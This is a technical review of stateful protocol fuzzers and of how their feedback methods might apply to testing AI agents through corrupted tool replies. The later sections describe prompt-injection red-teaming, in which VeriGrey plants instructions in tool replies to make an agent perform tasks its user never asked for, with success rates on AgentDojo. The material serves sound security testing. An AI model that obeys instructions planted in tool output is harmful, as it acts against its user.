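A tester who can't instrument a server's code, for example because it runs on somebody else's machine, can still use state feedback alone. Of the four options, this is also the closest to an agent tester's situation, since code coverage tells an agent tester little. State feedback alone clearly helped on the four FTP servers (Bftpd, LightFTP, ProFTPD and Pure-FTPd), the DNS server DNSmasq, and Kamailio, which handles internet calls. On Bftpd, it did about as well as the complete AFLNet. On OpenSSH and TinyDTLS,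 final coverage was only slightly higher than without feedback, but the fuzzer reached the same number of branches about six times sooner on OpenSSH and four times sooner on TinyDTLS. It made almost no difference on the other four servers.

Adding state feedback to code feedback raised average branch coverage by only 0.01%. Meng and colleagues suggest that response codes may be a poor definition of state. Overlap between the two signals, as with the Live555 shortcut, is probably also part of the reason, since state feedback adds information only when responses come in a new order from code that has already been covered.

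Meng and colleagues found a very large average increase in what they call state coverage, which counts transitions in the graph rather than distinct states. The average depends almost entirely on OpenSSH, where the count rose by 325 times, and DNSmasq, where it rose by 96 times. The median increase across the 12 servers was about 80%.

The transition count may also leave out transitions that the code-only version triggered. In the published algorithm, AFLNet updates its graph only when it saves a sequence. If the code-only version follows the same algorithm, it discards any sequence that shows a new transition without reaching a new branch, so that transition isn't added to its graph. Some of the increase could therefore come from recording transitions that both versions triggered. The branch counts don't have this problem, because ProFuzzBench measures them separately, from the server's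 own code.

Branch coverage is only a stand-in for finding bugs, and these experiments didn't count bugs. Généreux cites research in which coverage and bugs found were strongly correlated, and a study of test suites in which 4% more coverage exposed many more bugs. One set of 23-hour campaigns covered most of its branches in the first 15 minutes, so later gains are small but harder to get, and a difference of 1% or 2% on a server may be worth having. The average difference of 0.01% gives little reason to expect more bugs, though there could still be a few that depend on an unusual order of messages.

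The last two rows of the table concern the choice of seeds. AFLNet's usual mixture of queue order and state scores recorded more transitions than either method alone, but queue order alone covered slightly more code. State scores alone did worst. Généreux calculates from the same results that they covered 2.04% fewer branches than queue order on average, and 5.07% fewer on the four FTP servers. Meng and colleagues recommend the mixture for most purposes and queue order for testers who mainly want code coverage.

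On Pure-FTPd, the mixture recorded 24% more transitions than queue order but covered 8.58% fewer branches. Each of the ten queue-order runs covered more code than any of the ten mixed runs. Time spent on unusual response sequences seems to have left less time for exploring the code on this server.

### Too few states and too many

The results for individual servers suggest two ways response codes can fail to guide the fuzzer. This table compares code feedback alone with combined code and state feedback on six of the servers. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen run with both covers more branches than one with code feedback alone, so 0.5 means no difference.

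| Server | Transitions, code only | Transitions, both | Change in branches | Probability of covering more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCMTK | 3.0 | 3.0 | +0.32% | 0.56 |
| Live555 | 75.1 | 87.9 | +0.31% | 0.53 |
| Bftpd | 170.5 | 334.0 | +1.38% | 0.72 |
| LightFTP | 179.0 | 388.7 | −2.42% | 0.21 |
| DNSmasq | 282.5 | 27,364.0 | −0.28% | 0.43 |
| OpenSSH | 93.5 | 30,480.9 | −1.10% | 0.20 |

DCMTK, a server for medical images, has too few states for state feedback to help much. AFLNet found three transitions with or without it. Once AFLNet has seen all three, it can't count a later sequence as new based on the server's responses, even if the server behaves differently inside. The state scores can't help much either, because there are so few states to choose from.

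OpenSSH has the opposite problem, because there was almost always another new transition to find. At 20 sequences per second, a day's fuzzing allows only about 57 runs for each of the 30,481 transitions. If most of the transitions came from separate sequences, the queue would fill with seeds that AFLNet hardly had time to alter, and the few seeds that led to new code would be hard to find.

It also seems unlikely that all these transitions represent real differences in the server. A graph needs at least 175 states to hold so many, far more than the number of meaningful stages in an SSH login. SSH encrypts its messages once the client and server have agreed on keys, so AFLNet may have been reading encrypted bytes as response codes, although Meng and colleagues don't give a cause. If so, AFLNet would often have counted a new random number as a new state.

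Very low or very high numbers of transitions are warning signs, but the count doesn't predict how well state feedback will work. Bftpd and LightFTP both serve FTP and ended with similar, moderate numbers of transitions, yet state feedback came with more coverage on one and less on the other. DNSmasq had over 27,000 transitions and is still one of the six servers on which state feedback alone clearly beat no feedback. Meng and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of states and the change in code coverage.

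Of the 12 servers, only Bftpd showed what Meng and colleagues count as a substantial gain from adding state feedback (a probability of at least 0.71). They name LightFTP instead in the text, but their table shows a loss there. The evidence for the gain on Bftpd is weak. With ten runs each, two identical fuzzers would differ by at least as much as the two tested did on Bftpd about one time in ten, so one such result among 12 servers is not surprising. The losses on LightFTP and OpenSSH are less likely to be chance, since identical fuzzers would differ that much only two or three times in a hundred.

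### Would well-formed messages help?

Généreux built AFLNet-Packmute to test whether malformed messages are what makes state feedback less useful. It can use FTP's syntax to alter a request while keeping it well formed. It still sends some malformed requests on purpose, because the code that handles them needs testing too.

He then measured what each part of state feedback contributed, with and without the new alterations. His *basic* state feedback builds the graph, picks a state and alters the messages that belong to it, with no preference for particular states or seeds. *Favoured* selection adds the preferences described above, and he compared it with random selection.

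With well-formed requests, favoured seed selection contributed 0.84% more to branch coverage, and favoured state selection contributed 0.77% more. Basic state feedback contributed less. Généreux thinks valid requests may take the server further into its code, making each run slower and leaving time for fewer runs.

His thesis also reports that AFLNet usually alters just one message when it works on a chosen state, which may also matter. The implementation ends the altered part at the next response, even when that response repeats the previous response code. After the failed LightFTP login, for instance, AFLNet would normally alter only one of the four refused commands at a time, not all four as the published definition implies. With state feedback off, it alters a random stretch that can be anything from one message to the whole session. Basic state feedback therefore changes both where AFLNet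 alters the session and how much of it, and an experiment that switches the whole feature on or off can't separate the two effects.

So malformed messages explain some of the disappointing results, but probably not most of them. The improvements in favoured selection are smaller than the 1.2% range within which Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between rules, and they come from a single protocol, FTP. FTP is also one of the easier cases for AFLNet, because its responses carry readable codes and state feedback alone had clearly helped on all four FTP servers.

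## Defining server state by variables, memory or a language model

AFLNet treats the latest response code as the server's state, but a server can return the same code in several situations, as Live555 does with 200. *StateAFL* explains that a code indicates how the last request went, which may reveal little about the session as a whole.

In *NSFuzz* (2022), Qin, Hu and colleagues found a clear case of one response code covering several states in the source code of the FTP server Bftpd. Bftpd tracks the login in a variable called `state`. It responds with 503 to a request that comes too early in three situations: the client hasn't sent a user name, it hasn't sent a password, or it has logged in but tries to complete a renaming it never began. AFLNet merges all three, partly because it discards the text after each 503, which identifies the missing request ("PASS expected", for example).

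Response codes can also split one situation into many. In 12 hours on LightFTP, AFLNet built a graph with 23 states and 158 transitions. The server's record of the client's access rights has only four values: not logged in, read-only, allowed to create files, and full access. Qin and colleagues examined the graph by hand and found that it didn't separate these four. TLS, which encrypts web traffic, has no response codes, and neither does DTLS.

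### Variables that hold the state

A server has to store its state somewhere, and programmers often give it a variable of its own. SGFuzz, the fuzzer presented in *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing*, monitors variables of *enumerated* type, which can hold only values from a fixed list of names, such as INIT, READY and PLAY. As these values change, SGFuzz builds a tree of the states it has seen. Programmers also use enumerated types for error codes and settings, so SGFuzz has to trim the tree to keep irrelevant changes from swamping it. According to *APFuzz*, SGFuzz's rule picks out 388 variables in the medical-image server DCMTK, where manual inspection found five. It picks out none in Bftpd or LightFTP. (C programmers can also store a state as an ordinary integer, which the rule overlooks.)

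NSFuzz, Qin and colleagues' fuzzer, narrows the search by looking at where the server uses a variable. It first finds the *event loop*, the part of the program that receives a request, handles it and goes back for the next one. To do this, it sends a probe message and records which functions are active when the server reads the message. It then keeps only variables that the server both reads and writes inside the loop, and to which the server assigns only fixed values. This filter keeps Bftpd's `state` variable but excludes a running count of bytes.

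NSFuzz then adds code to the server so that every change to one of these variables updates an array in shared memory:

`shared_state[hash(var_id) ⊕ new_value] = 1`

`shared_state[hash(var_id) ⊕ old_value] = 0`

Here `var_id` identifies the variable, and the hash function turns it into a number. The array therefore marks the current value of every variable. After each request, NSFuzz hashes the array into a number and uses that as the state, so each combination of values normally counts as a separate state. On LightFTP, this produced five states (a starting state and the four levels of access) and 12 transitions.

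This graph is much easier to interpret than AFLNet's and is accurate about the variable that NSFuzz found. But it leaves out other things that affect how an FTP server reacts, such as the current directory or a half-finished rename.

The added code also makes the server send a signal whenever it is ready for another request, so NSFuzz spends little time waiting. On seven servers, NSFuzz ran between 2 and 56 times as many sequences per second as AFLNet. After four 12-hour runs per server, its branch coverage ranged from 4.0% lower than AFLNet's on DNSmasq to 25.5% higher on Pure-FTPd.

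APFuzz, from February 2026, pools the variables that NSFuzz's rule and a widened version of SGFuzz's rule select. To remove false candidates, it does a 30-minute trial run of AFLNet and records the values each variable takes. It keeps variables with three to nine different values and favours those with "state" in their names. In the mail server Exim, this reduces more than 400 candidates to two.

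The lower limit of three is questionable because it may exclude real state variables. Qin and colleagues cite Pure-FTPd's `loggedin` as a good example of a state variable, but if it is a plain yes-or-no flag, it has only two values and APFuzz's filter would discard it. The search also found no usable variables in the music server forked-daapd, Live555 or DNSmasq, so APFuzz's developers annotated variables by hand, although they describe their method as fully automatic.

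### Memory that outlasts a request

StateAFL identifies a server's state from its long-lived memory rather than from particular variables. Data that a server needs across requests must stay in memory longer than data it needs for only one, such as a response it is composing. StateAFL therefore adds code that tracks when the server allocates and frees each block of memory, and copies the blocks in use each time the server begins to respond. After the run, it discards the copies of short-lived blocks. The remaining copies may contain the login status, the current directory or a queue of unprocessed input.

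Two visits to the same state rarely leave identical memory, because details such as memory addresses vary between runs. An ordinary hash would give the two copies of memory unrelated values, so StateAFL uses a *locality-sensitive* hash, which gives similar values to similar contents. It treats two copies as the same state if their hashes differ by less than a threshold. To set the threshold, it runs each seed four times. The same messages should lead to the same states, so StateAFL treats any differences between these runs as noise and sets the threshold high enough to ignore 90% of them. If five inputs in a row produce new states during fuzzing, it treats the threshold as too low and raises it.

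The method needs no code to interpret the server's responses, and it works on protocols without response codes. But a login flag may occupy only a byte, so a hash that ignores small differences may miss it. This could be why StateAFL's graph of LightFTP, which had 11 states, also failed to separate the four levels of access. Copying and hashing memory also takes time, and StateAFL ran fewer sequences per second than AFLNet on six of the seven servers that Qin and colleagues tested.

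### Better states or faster runs

All four fuzzers need the server's source code. The table gives their average change in branch coverage compared with AFLNet. The third column averages the seven server results that Qin and colleagues published, and the last column comes from APFuzz's developers, who ran each fuzzer five times for 24 hours per server.

| Fuzzer | What counts as the state | Qin and colleagues | *APFuzz* |
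|---|---|---|---|
| SGFuzz | values of enumerated variables | – | −35.91% (2 servers) |
| NSFuzz | values of variables in the event loop | +9.9% | +8.56% (13 servers) |
| StateAFL | hashed long-lived memory | −2.9% | −0.34% (13 servers) |
| APFuzz | variables filtered by a trial run | – | +10.03% (13 servers) |

SGFuzz is built on a different fuzzing engine, libFuzzer, so its poor coverage on Live555 and OpenSSL may be unrelated to how it defines states.

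NSFuzz and APFuzz seem to have clear advantages, but both also run several times as many sequences per second as AFLNet. Two other tools help to separate the effect of speed from that of the state definition. HNPFuzzer keeps AFLNet's response codes and only runs each test faster. In *APFuzz*'s experiment, it covered 3.13% more branches than AFLNet on average. NSFuzz-v uses NSFuzz's variables without its faster exchange of messages. In *Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing* (Meng, Mirchev and colleagues, 2024), it covered fewer branches than AFLNet on four of six servers, and the average difference across all six works out at −0.7%. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their 2022 evaluation of NSFuzz didn't test the variables separately.

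APFuzz's results for individual servers raise the same doubt. On forked-daapd, DNSmasq and TinyDTLS, its graph contained only one state and one transition. Such a graph can't guide a fuzzer, yet APFuzz covered 15%, 36% and 16% more branches than AFLNet on these servers. The gains must come from something else, such as speed. On DNSmasq and TinyDTLS, they could also come from the language model that APFuzz uses to divide binary messages into fields before altering them.

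APFuzz's largest gain, 46% on Exim, is probably due mostly to a poor result for AFLNet. AFLNet covered 2,904 branches of Exim in 24 hours in this experiment, but about 3,860 on the same version in half the time in Qin and colleagues' experiment. NSFuzz covered roughly 4,200 branches in both experiments. Without Exim and the three servers with single-state graphs, APFuzz's average gain falls from 10% to 1.9%.

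The crash counts are more favourable to these fuzzers. On DNSmasq, TinyDTLS and Live555 together, StateAFL and NSFuzz each found 12 distinct crashes and APFuzz found 13, while AFLNet and HNPFuzzer each found eight. StateAFL's result is the most interesting because speed can't explain it. But the counts are small, and HNPFuzzer, which uses response codes, did as well as the others on DNSmasq. More accurate states may help to find bugs, but there is little sign that they increase coverage, which agrees with AFLNet's own ablation.

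### ChatAFL's plateau step

Meng, Mirchev and colleagues introduced ChatAFL in the same 2024 paper. It keeps AFLNet's response codes, graph and rules for saving sequences, and adds a language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, in three places.

The first addition gives the fuzzer a *grammar*, a template for each type of message that shows which parts are fixed and which the fuzzer can alter. ChatAFL asks the language model for the templates five times before fuzzing starts and keeps what most of the answers have in common. The researchers spent eight hours extracting the correct templates for RTSP, the video streaming protocol, from its specification and compared them with 50 answers from the model. All 50 answers matched for nine of the ten request types. For the tenth, `PLAY`, 15 answers left out an optional field.

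ChatAFL's second addition is to have the model insert missing request types into the recorded sessions used as seeds, two at a time. The benchmark's sessions for Live555 contain only four of the ten RTSP request types, and neither AFLNet nor NSFuzz produced any of the other six by altering those sessions. In a trial with 100 generated requests, Live555 accepted 55.1% without changes. Another 20.4% were for functions it doesn't support, and the remaining 24.5% had the wrong session ID. The model used the correct ID once the prompt included the server's responses.

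The third addition, the *plateau step*, is the most relevant to state. ChatAFL counts how many sequences in a row have produced neither a crash nor new coverage of code or states. When the count reaches 512, it does the following:

1. It takes the prefix of the current seed, with the server's responses, as a record of the exchange so far.
2. It sends the model this record, the name of the protocol and a sample message to show the format, and asks for the next client request that would move the server to a different state.
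3. It puts the model's message in place of the altered part, between the usual prefix and suffix, and runs the sequence.
4. It resets the count to zero and goes back to ordinary alterations.

Meng and colleagues chose the limit of 512 by trial. With a lower limit, the fuzzer would query the language model too often, and with a higher one it would stay stuck for longer.

Suppose the prefix is a single `SETUP` request and the server responded with 200. Almost any successful request could produce that code. But a language model that has learned RTSP can infer from the request and the code together that the server should now be ready to stream, and suggest `PLAY` or `RECORD`.

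To test this ability, Meng and colleagues gave the model histories that lead to each of RTSP's four states and requested the next message 100 times per state. They classified the answers by type of request:

| State | Would change the state | Valid, but no change | Wrong for this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| INIT | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| READY | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| PLAY | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| RECORD | 69% | 30% | 1% |

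In the official state machine, only two or three of the ten request types lead out of each state, so a random choice would succeed 20% to 30% of the time. The model clearly did better than that. However, the classification seems to measure knowledge of the protocol rather than the behaviour of a particular server. Live555, the server in the study, doesn't support `RECORD`, so it couldn't have confirmed the last row. RTSP is also a public standard that was very likely in the model's training data.

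### What ChatAFL gained

Meng and colleagues compared ChatAFL with AFLNet on six servers with text-based protocols, running each fuzzer ten times for 24 hours. On average, ChatAFL recorded 47.60% more state transitions and 29.55% more states, and covered 5.81% more branches. The gain in branches ranged from 2.38% on Live555 to 7.99% on ProFTPD. The state and transition counts come from response codes, so a fuzzer that sends more types of request will tend to score well on both even if it reaches few new internal states of the server.

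ChatAFL also found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, seven of them in Live555. AFLNet found three of the nine in the same amount of time, and NSFuzz found four. Neither found any that ChatAFL had missed.

One of the Live555 bugs requires the sequence `SETUP`, `PLAY`, `PAUSE`, `PLAY`. The server frees memory when it handles `PAUSE`, then uses that memory when it handles the second `PLAY`. The recorded sessions contain no `PAUSE`, and AFLNet never produced one in any run, so it could not find this bug. ChatAFL had `PAUSE` in its seeds from the start. The language model's list of request types therefore mattered at least as much for this bug as any judgement about the server's state.

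The researchers also added the three parts one after another. The grammars raised branch coverage by 3.04%, the richer seeds by another 0.82 percentage points, and the plateau step by another 1.95 points. The plateau step accounts for about a third of the total gain, and on Kamailio for most of it (4.78 of 7.02 points). This still doesn't prove that interpreting the history helps, because inserting a random well-formed message at each plateau might have achieved some of the same gain, which the experiment didn't test.

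Later experiments in *APFuzz* reproduced only some of these results. ChatAFL covered an average of 2.13% fewer branches than AFLNet across eight text-based servers. Its worst result was on Kamailio, where it covered 24% fewer branches, although Meng and colleagues had measured a gain there. Yet ChatAFL's graphs had about 35% more transitions than AFLNet's on average across the same servers. ChatAFL therefore appears to add transitions reliably, but not coverage. The two experiments used different versions of most servers, which may explain some of the disagreement. On forked-daapd, where the version was the same, ChatAFL beat AFLNet both times.

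### Models that write the state machine

ChatAFL's model only ever proposes the next message. In two other projects, a language model describes the whole state machine.

*Inferring State Machine from the Protocol Implementation via Large Language Model* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents ProtocolGPT, which uses GPT-4 to infer a server's state machine from its source code. A full code base was far too long for GPT-4's input at the time, so ProtocolGPT first selects the files that deal with states and divides them into pieces, then retrieves the relevant pieces for each prompt. It prompts GPT-4 to identify, in order, the files that define the states and messages, the states and messages themselves, and the messages that move the server from one state to another. ProtocolGPT repeats the process 20 times and keeps answers that appear in more than 80% of the attempts.

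Across six protocols, 91.42% of the transitions listed by Wei and colleagues' method were correct, and it found 87.09% of those that experts had identified in the code. GPT-4 without the source code scored 35.83% and 24.14%, respectively. Knowing a protocol well enough to suggest a sensible next message, as in ChatAFL's case study, is much easier than knowing how a particular server implements it. Servers also differ from their specifications. The standard for IKEv2, which sets up encrypted connections, describes 17 transitions, but Wei and colleagues counted between 19 and 65 in four implementations. They report that AFLNet covered 22.23% more statements on average with these state machines and that the work uncovered two new vulnerabilities.

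ChatFuMe, described in *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2025), reduces language model use by having the model write a short program that generates random message sequences. The program sets the probability that one type of message follows another. For MQTT, a messaging protocol for small devices, it might follow a connection request with a subscription 30% of the time. After 20,000 to 50,000 sequences, ChatFuMe summarises the failures for the model, which then recommends adding or removing a state. Because one program can produce any number of sequences, ChatFuMe made only 16 calls to the model and used 5,980 *tokens* (the units of text used to measure model use) in a one-hour comparison, while ChatAFL made 160 calls and used 216,596 tokens.

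ChatFuMe found 12 potential bugs, eight of them in PyModbus, a library for industrial control systems. It doesn't measure coverage because it adds no code to the server, so the savings can't be weighed against any loss in thoroughness compared with ChatAFL. Its "states" are also types of message. It plans which message comes next but doesn't check what state the server is in when that message arrives.

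These results date from 2024 and 2025, and most involve models much weaker than current ones. Current models would probably suggest better messages and could read far more source code at once, but they would still need evidence about the particular server under test.

### Outside, inside and by interpretation

A fuzzer can therefore identify a server's state in three ways. AFLNet uses only the server's responses. SGFuzz, NSFuzz, StateAFL and APFuzz use the server's variables or memory. In ChatAFL's plateau step, a language model infers the state from the history of requests and responses.

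The Live555 shortcut from `SETUP` straight to the playing state shows how much the definition of state can matter. The server returns the usual 200, but a fuzzer that monitored the right variable would detect that it had started to play. A language model given `SETUP` followed by 200 would probably classify the server as only ready to play, as the specification suggests. The model's interpretation is least reliable where a program departs from expected behavior, and testers most want to find those departures.

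Neither reading from outside nor interpretation by a language model needs access to the server's code, and interpretation can also distinguish situations that share a response code. But ChatAFL uses the model's interpretation only to obtain a message, then discards it. Its graph still consists of response codes, so if the message puts the server in a new situation that produces a familiar series of codes, AFLNet's rules won't count the state as new. To use interpreted states as feedback, a fuzzer would have to label them consistently, so that two runs receive the same label exactly when they are in the same situation.

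## Which part of a protocol fuzzer corresponds to which part of an agent test

A tester who corrupts tool replies seems to be doing what AFLNet does. Two programs exchange messages, the tester alters one of them, and the rest of the exchange shows the effect. Most parts of one kind of test have a counterpart in the other:

| | AFLNet testing a server | Corrupting an agent's tool replies |
|---|---|---|
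| Target | the server program | the agent: the language model and the program that runs it |
| Tester's role | a client | the tools, or a go-between in front of the real tools |
| What the tester alters | requests to the server | replies to the agent |
| What the tester observes | the server's responses and its code coverage | the agent's tool calls and final answer, and the tools' true replies |
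| Reset | terminate the server and delete leftover files | start a new transcript and restore the tools' data |
| Sign of failure | a crash | a harmful or needless call, a wrong result, or a false report to the user |

AFLNet has more freedom than an agent tester in what it alters. It can insert, duplicate or delete whole requests, but a tool reply exists only as the answer to a call, so the tester can only change the reply or replace it with an error, then wait for the agent's next call. AFLNet also ends each session with the recorded requests that followed the altered one. An agent test has no recorded ending to replay, because the agent composes the rest of the exchange after reading the corrupted reply.

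Resetting the agent is easy, since its past consists of the transcript and any notes it keeps between sessions. The tools are harder to reset. A tester can delete a booking from a simulated airline's records but can't unsend a real email.

A crash is also much easier to recognise than an agent's mistake. An agent that books the wrong flight finishes normally, so someone has to write a check for each task. AgentDojo, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used to evaluate VeriGrey, comes with handwritten checks. A failed check doesn't prove that the corrupted reply caused the mistake, because runs of the same task often end differently even when no reply is corrupted.

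### The reply is an input

The biggest mismatch is in what the tester observes. When AFLNet sends `PASS bar`, the server replies with the code 530, which is output from the program under test and can therefore reveal something about its state. When a tester tells the agent that the Lisbon flight costs €336, the price is input that the tester made up, so it reveals nothing about the agent. The agent's output is what it does next, so the strict counterpart of a response code is the agent's next tool call.

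The correspondence is easy to get backwards because a tool reply is a kind of server response, with the tool as the server and the agent as its client. AFLNet acts as a client to test a server, and a tester who corrupts tool replies reverses those roles.

VeriGrey uses the strict counterpart. It plants instructions in tool replies to see whether the agent will carry out a task its user never requested. It records the name and arguments of every tool call. If an altered text leads to a new sequence of calls, VeriGrey saves the text as a seed. It creates one variant of the seed if the text led the agent to a new tool, another if it produced a new transition between tools, and a third if the whole sequence was new.

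To test how much this feedback helps, Zhang and colleagues ran one campaign for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. Each campaign had at most 100 agent runs, and the average campaign had 8.7 planted tasks to accomplish. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey accomplished 70.7% of the planted tasks with feedback and 59.6% without it. On the tasks that AgentDojo rates as hard, it accomplished 43.3% with feedback and 21.6% without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewarding new calls favours long, complex sequences, which the hard tasks require.

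So feedback from an agent's output can help even with 100 runs, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of sequences or more that AFLNet sends in a day. But the experiment probably measured more than the effect of the rule for saving and reusing texts. VeriGrey uses a language model to write the variants and normally shows it which tools the agent called last time. The version without feedback uses no information from tool calls, so its language model presumably didn't have this information either. VeriGrey also searches only for a text that works where the benchmark allows planted text, for example in an email or on a web page, and doesn't select which reply to corrupt.

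Tool calls don't describe the whole situation, though. The same search for flights can return a list, an empty list or an error, and the call looks identical in all three cases. The true reply reports the tools' state directly, or at least the part of it that the call asked about. It reports the agent's state only indirectly, through the call that caused it. A booking confirmation shows that the agent decided to book, for instance, but not whether it had compared the price with the €300 limit. (The delivered reply does become part of the agent's state, since it stays in the transcript. Knowing what an agent has read still leaves open what it will do with it.)

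### Fuzzers that test the client

Protocol researchers have tested clients too, although less often than servers. Their client tests are a closer model for agent testing and use several kinds of feedback.

de Ruiter and Poll applied active learning to both servers and clients of TLS. To test a client, their program plays the server. It sends the messages that a server might send, in any order, and records how the client reacts. A person then inspects the resulting state machine for behaviour that shouldn't be there. The only feedback is the client's output, which corresponds to an agent's tool calls. Across servers and clients, the method exposed new security flaws in three TLS implementations.

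Learning such a model takes many queries, because the learner has to determine the effect of each type of message in every state. The model of the client in the GnuTLS library, for example, has seven states and eight types of message, which gives 56 transitions. An agent may react differently to the same reply from one run to the next, so a tester would need several runs for each transition.

*The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* (2021) also covers the client and server sides of Hostap's TLS library, but it identifies states from the program's memory as well as its output. In a simple agent, the closest equivalent to that memory is the transcript. A tester can read all of it, but two transcripts are unlikely to be identical, so the tester still has to decide which differences matter.

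*FitM* (short for "Fuzzer in the Middle"; Maier, Bittner and colleagues, 2022) describes a fuzzer that tests a client and a server in turns. The fuzzer collects what the server sends, alters it and feeds it to the client, then uses the client's replies as material for the next round with the server. When a program has sent something and is waiting for more input, the fuzzer can save a snapshot of the program and resume from it later.

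FitM saves a new snapshot only if the input made the program execute code in a new way and also produced new output. Many outputs differ only in a timestamp or a sequence number, so FitM compares them character by character and discards those too similar to earlier ones. An agent test could reuse only the output check, because code coverage is of little use for agents.

In a 15-hour trial with LightFTP and a standard FTP client, FitM kept exchanges going for up to ten round trips, compared with five for AFLNet. But it reached only about 5% more blocks of code, so the longer exchanges exposed little new server behaviour. FitM also found a buffer overflow in the client, which AFLNet couldn't have found because it replaces the client.

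*No Peer, no Cry* (Bars, Schloegel and colleagues, 2024) presents Fuzztruction-Net, a fuzzer that disturbs the program producing the messages instead of altering the messages directly. To test a client, it injects faults into a real server, for example by changing a value in the server's memory, reversing a decision or making it call the wrong function. The server then encrypts and sends the resulting odd message as usual, so the client accepts it as genuine and processes it.

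Fuzztruction-Net's only feedback is the code coverage of the program under test. It first tries a few faults at each possible location, saves those that reach new code, and then varies and combines them. Bars and colleagues chose not to track protocol states. They argue that state feedback assumes the fuzzer can keep a conversation going with altered messages, which existing fuzzers often can't do.

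On nine servers, Fuzztruction-Net covered 16% more branches on average than the best of three other fuzzers, one of which was AFLNet. It was better on six servers, worse on two and about equal on Live555. The wider study found 23 new bugs, five of them in clients: two in curl and one each in the OpenSSH, Dropbear and LibreSSL clients. (Bars and colleagues describe their fuzzer as the first that can test both servers and clients, but FitM had already found its client bug two years earlier.)

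Most faults that end the conversation early also lead to low coverage, so Fuzztruction-Net soon stops using them. Feedback from tool calls wouldn't necessarily rule out such faults. If a corrupted reply makes the agent give up at once, the shortened sequence of calls may be new, and a tester using VeriGrey's rule would save it.

The nearest equivalent of Fuzztruction-Net in agent testing would be to corrupt a tool's data before the tool generates its reply. For example, the tester could change a fare in a simulated airline's database to €336, so that the search result, the booking page and the receipt all show the same wrong price. This tests how the agent handles consistently wrong information. If the tester changes only the search result, the agent may see the correct fare in the next reply, so the test also shows whether it notices the contradiction.

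### What the tools returned and what the agent saw

When a tester alters a reply on its way to the agent, what the agent reads differs from what happened. The tester has to record both, as this invented run shows. The user again wants a flight to Lisbon for under €300, and the tester raises the first price.

| Agent's call | True reply | Delivered reply |
|---|---|---|
| search for Friday flights | one flight, €240 | one flight, €336 |
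| search for Saturday flights | one flight, €280 | one flight, €280 |
| book the Saturday flight | booked, €280 | booked, €280 |

The agent paid €280 for a flight when the true replies listed one for €240. It acted sensibly, because the only Friday flight in the delivered replies was over budget. The tester needs the delivered replies to judge the agent's decisions and the true replies to know what state the tools are in.

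The distinction matters even more when replies guide the search. If the fuzzer counts each new delivered reply as a discovery, it can raise the Friday price to €337, €338 and so on, and count a discovery each time, although nothing new has happened in the agent or the tools. By contrast, the true reply about Saturday came from the real tool after a call that the agent chose to make, even though the tester indirectly caused it.

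*Bleem* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem in network protocols. The fuzzer sits between a real client and a real server, intercepts the packets they send, and delivers altered versions. It determines the system's state only from the packets that the client and server sent, and ignores those it delivered itself because they "cannot reflect the internal state".

Bleem reduces each packet to a label by keeping only fields that can take a small, fixed set of values, such as the packet type. It discards random connection numbers and other details that would make every session look different. It then defines the state of the whole system as the message one side is about to send, paired with the last message the other side sent. Luo and colleagues use pairs because a server may give the same error message to two different mistakes, and the pair distinguishes them.

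An agent tester could build similar pairs from tool calls and true replies. In an undisturbed Lisbon run, the agent checks the baggage rules after the search tool finds a flight, which gives the pair ⟨agent: check baggage | tool: flight found⟩. In the corrupted run, the agent searches again, which gives ⟨agent: search | tool: flight found⟩. The second pair looks odd by itself, since an agent that has found a suitable flight has little reason to keep looking. Bleem builds its states from what the two sides really sent, but it also labels each transition with the type of alteration it made. Here the label would record a changed price, which would explain the second search.

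Bleem is probably the closest precedent for using tool replies as feedback. It needs no access to either program's code, and it uses messages from both sides to choose where to make its next alteration. In 24-hour tests on widely used protocol implementations, it covered 35.7% more branches than AFLNet on average. Luo and colleagues also used it to find 15 new vulnerabilities, six of which AFLNet also found. These comparisons cover the whole tool, including its handling of packet formats, so they don't show how much this feedback contributed. Packets also have fields with a few fixed values, which many tool replies lack.

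Bars and colleagues object that altering messages in transit makes the two sides disagree about the state of the session, because the sender doesn't know what the receiver got. In an FTP example from Maier and colleagues, if the user name never reaches the server, the client may receive the welcome message again when it expects a password request. Such disagreements hinder a protocol fuzzer because they often end the session before anything interesting happens.

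In an agent test, the tester may want to study the disagreement itself. Suppose the booking tool reserves a seat, but the tester delivers a timeout error. If the agent tries again, the user may end up with two tickets. A real network fault could cause the same mistake. The session is also less likely to break off than in a protocol test, because a language model can read almost any text as a reply.

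### Five premises

The argument for using tool replies to choose the next corruption depends on five premises. A *situation* here means the state of the tools and what the agent has read and done so far.

1. *Tool replies identify the agent's situation.* A reply describes the tools, and two agents can receive the same reply while following different plans. *StateAFL* points out that many network protocols include little or no state information in their messages, and tool replies were not designed to convey it either.

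2. *Whether a corrupted reply makes the agent fail depends on the situation.* It may depend mostly on the type of fault and the model. If an agent believes any plausible price wherever it appears, a tester can discover this weakness almost anywhere in a run and has no need for guidance.

3. *The tester can reach the same situation again.* An agent may make different calls after identical replies, and the tools may have changed in the meantime. Even with servers, recordings go out of date: when Bars and colleagues turned on Live555's login, which uses a new random value each time, the fuzzers that replay traffic never logged in, although their recording contained a successful login.

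4. *The tester can recognise a new situation.* Dates, reference numbers and small changes in wording can make almost every reply look new. If the tester removes near-duplicates, as Maier and colleagues do, a flight at €240 and one at €340 may count as the same reply, even though only one is within the budget.

5. *Guidance finds more failures than random choice at the same cost.* In Liu and colleagues' comparison, AFLNet's state scores gave no significant advantage over random selection on any of six servers, despite far more runs than an agent tester can usually afford. VeriGrey's result is more encouraging, but its feedback came from the agent's tool calls and guided what to put in a reply, not which reply to corrupt.

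## When a sequence of tool replies identifies a state

Whether tool replies can identify an agent's situation depends on when two situations count as the same. So far, *state* has meant whatever in a system's past still affects how it will react, but a tester needs a version of this definition that an experiment can contradict.

### Same future, same state

A session's *history* is everything that has happened in it so far, and a *continuation* is any series of further inputs. In automata theory, two histories lead to the same state if every continuation produces the same outputs after both. A single continuation that produces different outputs proves that the states differ. On an FTP server, for example, `PASS foo` distinguishes a client that has just connected from one that has sent `USER foo`, because it logs in only the second.

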